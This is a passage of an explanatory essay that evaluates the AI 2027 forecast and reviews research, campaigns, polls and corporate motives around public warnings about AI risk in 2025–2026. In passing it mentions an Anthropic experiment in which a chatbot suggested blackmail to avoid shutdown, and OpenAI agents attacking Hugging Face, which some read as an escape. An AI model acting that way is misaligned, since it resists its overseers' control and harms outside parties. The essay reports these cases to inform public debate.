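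OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion that AI 2027 predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph. The graph showed faster growth than the model did, so the error had made the forecast look less accurate.

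This result partly answers titotal's criticism. The model's near-term projection of time horizons held up well, despite its weak foundations. But the curve bends most sharply in later years, so a good match over the first months doesn't confirm that part.

The largest shortfall was in *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. When Newman's newsletter, Second Thoughts, discussed the grading, one of the forecast's authors explained that most of the low score came from their revised estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 was published before METR's experiment on programmers, and AI Futures Project later acknowledged that the forecast's uplift figure for early 2025 had been too high.

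*Checking in on AI-2027*, written by a reader of the scenario, rated the forecast more favorably than the forecasters later did. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The reader credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% in August, while the forecasters credited it with 74.5%. Anthropic had published two results for the model, and the higher one came from letting it make several attempts at each problem and submitting the most promising. Neither figure is false, so people grading a forecast, including their own, can make it look better or worse by choosing which result to count.

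The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. By then the authors combined three methods to predict when AI would automate coding, instead of relying only on time horizons. One method was based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and each author stated how much weight they gave each method. This addressed part of the criticism because the forecast no longer depended so heavily on one curve, but it still depended on the authors' judgement in setting the weights.

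### A prediction with no appendix

In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. This prediction was at least as bold as anything Kokotajlo and Lifland claimed, and Anthropic had far more influence, but it published no model or list of milestones with it. No one could test the prediction until someone wrote down what it meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a precise definition of powerful AI, worked out what would have to happen along the way, and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true on that definition. Critics could argue only with Redwood's version, which Anthropic could say it had never meant. *AI 2027* received much more criticism, largely because enough was published with it for critics to find its mistakes.

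### What an outsider could have known, and when

Most of what a careful reader needed was public long before it was easy to find.

| What the reader needed to know | First public | Stated on the scenario's website |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 was not the authors' median | 3 April 2025, in a footnote and on Alexander's blog | 22 November 2025, on the front page |
| A revised model gave later dates | 8 June 2025, without an announcement | July 2025 |
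| The time-horizon graph did not come from the model | June 2025, in titotal's critique | December 2025 |

By the end of June 2025, readers of the critique and the authors' reply knew about the later medians, the arbitrary curve and the faulty graph. To find either document, a reader had to follow a forum where people argue about code, or know someone who did. A minister's adviser who had heard Kokotajlo on a podcast in April had no particular reason to look there in June. The forecast had reached that adviser through weak ties, which did not reliably pass on corrections.

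On the day of publication, the adviser could have protected himself with very little expertise and no opinion about growth curves. He could have asked the authors for the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, instead of the most likely year, and the answer would have been below 50%. He could also have opened the paper on timelines, which showed FutureSearch's median of 2032 on the same graph as the earlier medians.

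The remaining disagreement is about the world, so reading the code cannot resolve it. In April 2028, the judges of Kulveit's bet will compare the scenario with what has happened. Basch's bet on the superhuman coder comes due at the end of that year.

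## What changes the minds of the public and of officials?

To learn whether a warning such as AI 2027 changes minds, researchers have to compare the opinions of people who received it with those of similar people who didn't. A few have done this with other warnings about AI.

### News stories about extinction

Critics of the AI safety field often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real stories that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that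 differences in writing would not affect the results.

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. After correction for the number of tests, chance could easily explain this last result.

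The stories did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so it is not known how long the added concern lasted.

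Survey respondents can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with limited time has to choose which to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from other dangers, but leaves open whether it affects funding, regulation or which experts get a hearing.

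### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the audience's opinions at the start and end of the event.

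Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose one bracket, to 60–80%, although 61% of people did not change their answer. The people who knew the least changed their answers the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
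|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The bottom row describes two people who changed their minds. The survey also asked only after the event how much people had known beforehand. By then, someone impressed by the talk might have concluded that they had known little.

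There was no control group, and the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Some of those who answered both surveys may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares and Kestin, the two people on stage, also wrote the study. A better design would let people register for two evenings, assign them to one at random, and survey everyone after the first. Surveying them again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

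Field's reading experiment found no clear effect in AI experts, but it had less than 1% as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi's. Together, the studies suggest that a single warning changes newcomers' views slightly and well-informed people's views hardly at all.

### Jobs and children

Campaigners need people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. The survey, run in October 2025, was designed to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so they typically saw every message about three times.

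Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives. These explanations come from other research, and the survey did not test them.

The method ranks messages against one another, so extinction could come last even if every message moved people to act. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can sharply lower the theme's average, as a single line about AI as a therapist did for mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organizations, and they did not check whether anyone later signed anything.

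The messages people click on can differ from the ones they say would move them. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. After it flopped, he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

How people understand a message also depends on what they already think AI is. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe the *frames*, or ready-made interpretations, that people use to keep up with fast-moving news, talk to outsiders, assign responsibility and weigh competing goals. People disagree over whether engineers design an AI system's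 abilities or those abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether the system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development or speed it up.

By this account, someone who sees AI as a tool would probably read the attack on Hugging Face as a company's failure to secure its product, while someone who sees AI as a mind would read it as an escape. Anthis and colleagues warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame. They set out to build a theory and did not test whether any frame persuades people. Their interviewees worked in AI, so the public may think differently.

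### Who pays the messenger

In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced video makers who had previously covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to concern AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or catastrophe.

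Other groups pay established channels directly. ControlAI, a British non-profit, got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

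The AI industry spends far more, mostly on politics. The Inquirer reports that Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump back super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The best known, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with pledges of more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. This is over 80 times what FLI planned to spend on creators in a year. A sister organization announced a $10 million advertising campaign promoting a single national AI policy.

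Suppose a viewer sees a warning about AI on a science channel, another from a comedian and a third from someone who reviews books. She has trusted each of them for years, and would reasonably think that three people had each come to worry about AI on their own. If one foundation paid for all three videos, its decision to fund them is a common cause of all three, much as Ben's test was the common source of what Goran heard. Each video may name its sponsor, but none will mention the other two. Political money can be just as hard to trace to one source. Leading the Future supports candidates through two groups, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

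A paid message can still be true, and the person delivering it may have thought about the subject. Hank Green, who hosts SciShow, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us but wants viewers to hear a range of views. The channel's sponsored episode is therefore poor evidence of what he believes. To judge how many people are independently worried, a viewer would have to know which creators took up the subject before anyone offered them money.

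### Many signatures at once

An open letter shows readers that many credible people share a view, which may help persuade those who need to hear a claim from several sources before they believe it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

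In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement called for no specific action, whereas the pause letter would have delayed these companies' work by six months, which probably helps explain why their leaders were willing to sign the statement.

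Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement may have helped, but Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies the week before it appeared, so those private conversations could explain his decision equally well. When a polling firm read the statement to 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with it. But few people looked for the claim on their own. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both letters.

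An open letter is weaker evidence than its list of names suggests. Signatories endorse a text somebody else wrote, often after seeing who has already signed, and readers never learn how many people declined. A vaguer text will also attract more signatures. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and two months later the head of Anthropic used almost the same title for an essay.

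### September 2026, in order

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to placing the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei, so the three men's judgements were not independent, but rivals seldom endorse each other's proposals.

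On Sunday, in Ireland, President Trump said that people who wanted to slow AI down were a negative force. On Monday he published six posts about AI. Gulf News reported that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, compared it with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. He also said America must not lose a race with China. Stan (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Trump objected on the grounds of motives and rivalry, and said little about what AI systems can do.

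Officials mostly sided with their parties. Vice President Vance, who had read AI 2027 the year before, and the Republican Speaker of the House backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act. But on Tuesday the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon headlined a Washington event in favour of stronger controls. Abroad, the UN human rights chief called for urgent action. China's security minister had warned on Sunday that AI endangered his country because foreign powers might use it against China.

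Trump then took some steps that a worried president might take. Axios reported that after his meeting with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes that he called it a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves. The accord is voluntary, so it committed him to very little, and he did not take back the word "hoax". He may have wanted to reassure voters, keep the companies on his side, or guard against a danger he took more seriously than he admitted.

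### Did opinion move?

Americans were already uneasy about AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that only 21% thought people were making too much of AI, while 36% thought they were making too little of it. When Pew asked an open question about risks, a notable share of people mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films decades older than any of the campaigns.

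The broadest measure of public opinion on AI has hardly changed. Pew found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and 50% in 2025. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, gives 52% again for its latest survey, with 9% more excited than concerned. Roser found more negative than positive views in all five surveys he compared, but many people chose a middle answer when a survey offered one.

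Wording matters even more in questions about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73%. In October, only 33% told ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos that there was a high risk of extinction. These figures are compatible, since someone who sees a moderate risk may well be concerned without calling the risk high. The difference between 63% in September and 33% in October therefore doesn't show a fall.

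Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share was holding steady. Quinnipiac's 73% might reflect a real rise, but Quinnipiac asked a different question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) concluded in late September that concern was growing. Concern probably rose somewhat from an already high level.

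People still worried less about extinction than about other risks. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Two years earlier, Hoes and Gilardi had also found that people worried more about immediate dangers.

### Did it divide by party?

In June 2025, Pew found almost no difference between the parties: 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Polls in autumn 2026 found a gap between the parties on nearly every question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports one of the widest gaps, from a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September.

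| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 points | The Blaze |
| Companies should pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 points | The Blaze |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points | Labow |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points | The Pulse of NH |
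| There is a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points | The Pulse of NH |

The first two rows compare people by their 2024 vote instead of by party. In that survey, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The gap probably existed before Trump's posts. The Politico survey began the day before he posted, although some people answered it afterwards. Another poll suggests that Democrats' concern was growing for reasons unrelated to the posts. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. The later surveys found wider gaps than Politico's, but their questions were different. To isolate the effect of the posts, a pollster would have needed to ask Republicans the same question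 on 11 and 18 September.

Trump did not persuade most of his party. More than half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and only 31% of all adults approved of his handling of it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten adults, with little difference between the parties, thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties disagreed more about competing with China and protecting the environment. Support for outright bans was weaker, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

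Elections may move officials more than arguments about extinction do. Less than two weeks before the November vote, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* reported that some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the administration's approach to AI, mainly because it supported data centres, which about two-thirds of Americans opposed. A candidate who opposes data centres to keep his seat may vote for the same restrictions as one who fears superintelligence.

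### The warnings or the incidents?

OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before Amodei published his essay. Gulf News noted that worry had been mounting for weeks. The autumn polls came after both the incidents and the warnings, so we can't tell from them which changed people's minds.

The attack and the executives' warnings also reinforced each other. Amodei's essay would have sounded more speculative without the attack, and many people may have heard of the attack only because famous executives were arguing about it. An experiment could separate their effects by randomly assigning people to read an account of the attack, a warning from an executive, both, or neither. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of those who read neither called AI a serious threat, compared with 36% who read about the attack, 33% who read the warning, and 45% who read both. The separate effects add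 up to 9 points, but reading both raises the share by 15. That would suggest that a warning persuades people mainly by explaining what an incident means.

The investor Mark Cuban blamed a third cause, social media algorithms, which he claimed amplify hostility to AI far more than enthusiasm for it (TechSpot, *Mark Cuban says social media-fueled AI backlash poses a bigger threat*, 2026). His claim is plausible, but he offered no measurements, and the platforms hold the data that could test it. TechSpot also says that covert Chinese campaigns against American data centres, which OpenAI and X claimed to have found, had little impact.

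### Why would a company warn about its own product?

A statement that harms the person who makes it is usually more believable, which is why courts sometimes accept admissions they would otherwise exclude as hearsay. By that reasoning, Amodei's essay is strong evidence, because he knows Anthropic's systems better than outsiders do and slower development could cost his company a lot of money. Trump's question about industry leaders who ask for regulation rests on the same assumption, that no business would want it.

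But some businesses have wanted regulation. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the US government regulate tobacco. Its rivals opposed the law, complaining that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. The AI industry's super PACs similarly complain that the regulation AI safety groups favour would benefit Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

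Warnings of extinction may also work as advertising, because they imply that AI is powerful. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that such talk had increased investment. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the growth and the worry about AI. They also note that many academics and others with no company to promote signed the 2023 statement. Risto Uuk works for FLI, which campaigns on these risks, and a lack of evidence for the advertising theory does not refute it. Stocks fell during the September alarm, whereas successful advertising should have raised them, though investors may have been reacting to the prospect of regulation.

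The same executive can be frightened of AI and also notice that saying so impresses customers. Evidence can only shift the balance between these two motives, and a warning shifts it very little because sincere and cynical companies would both issue one. If a sincere company had a 60% chance of warning the public and a cynical one 40%, a warning would favour sincerity by only 1.5 to 1. If their chances of accepting a costly and binding limit were 30% and 3%, accepting it would favour sincerity by 10 to 1.

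One test of this kind is whether a company supports rules that would restrict it at least as much as its smaller competitors. Another is whether Anthropic and OpenAI let their promised evaluators publish unwelcome findings in full, since Anthropic has removed parts of some of METR's. A third is which political groups a company funds. In April, the Inquirer listed OpenAI among the backers of super PACs that attack AI safety campaigners as "doomers", and in September OpenAI's chief executive agreed that the industry should slow down. His statement would seem less sincere if that support continued unchanged after September, and more sincere if it stopped.

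None of these tests would show whether the warnings are true. Philip Morris may have supported regulation to protect its market share, but cigarettes still cause cancer. The best evidence of motives would be executives' private messages to one another, which outsiders usually see only when a court or legislature demands them.
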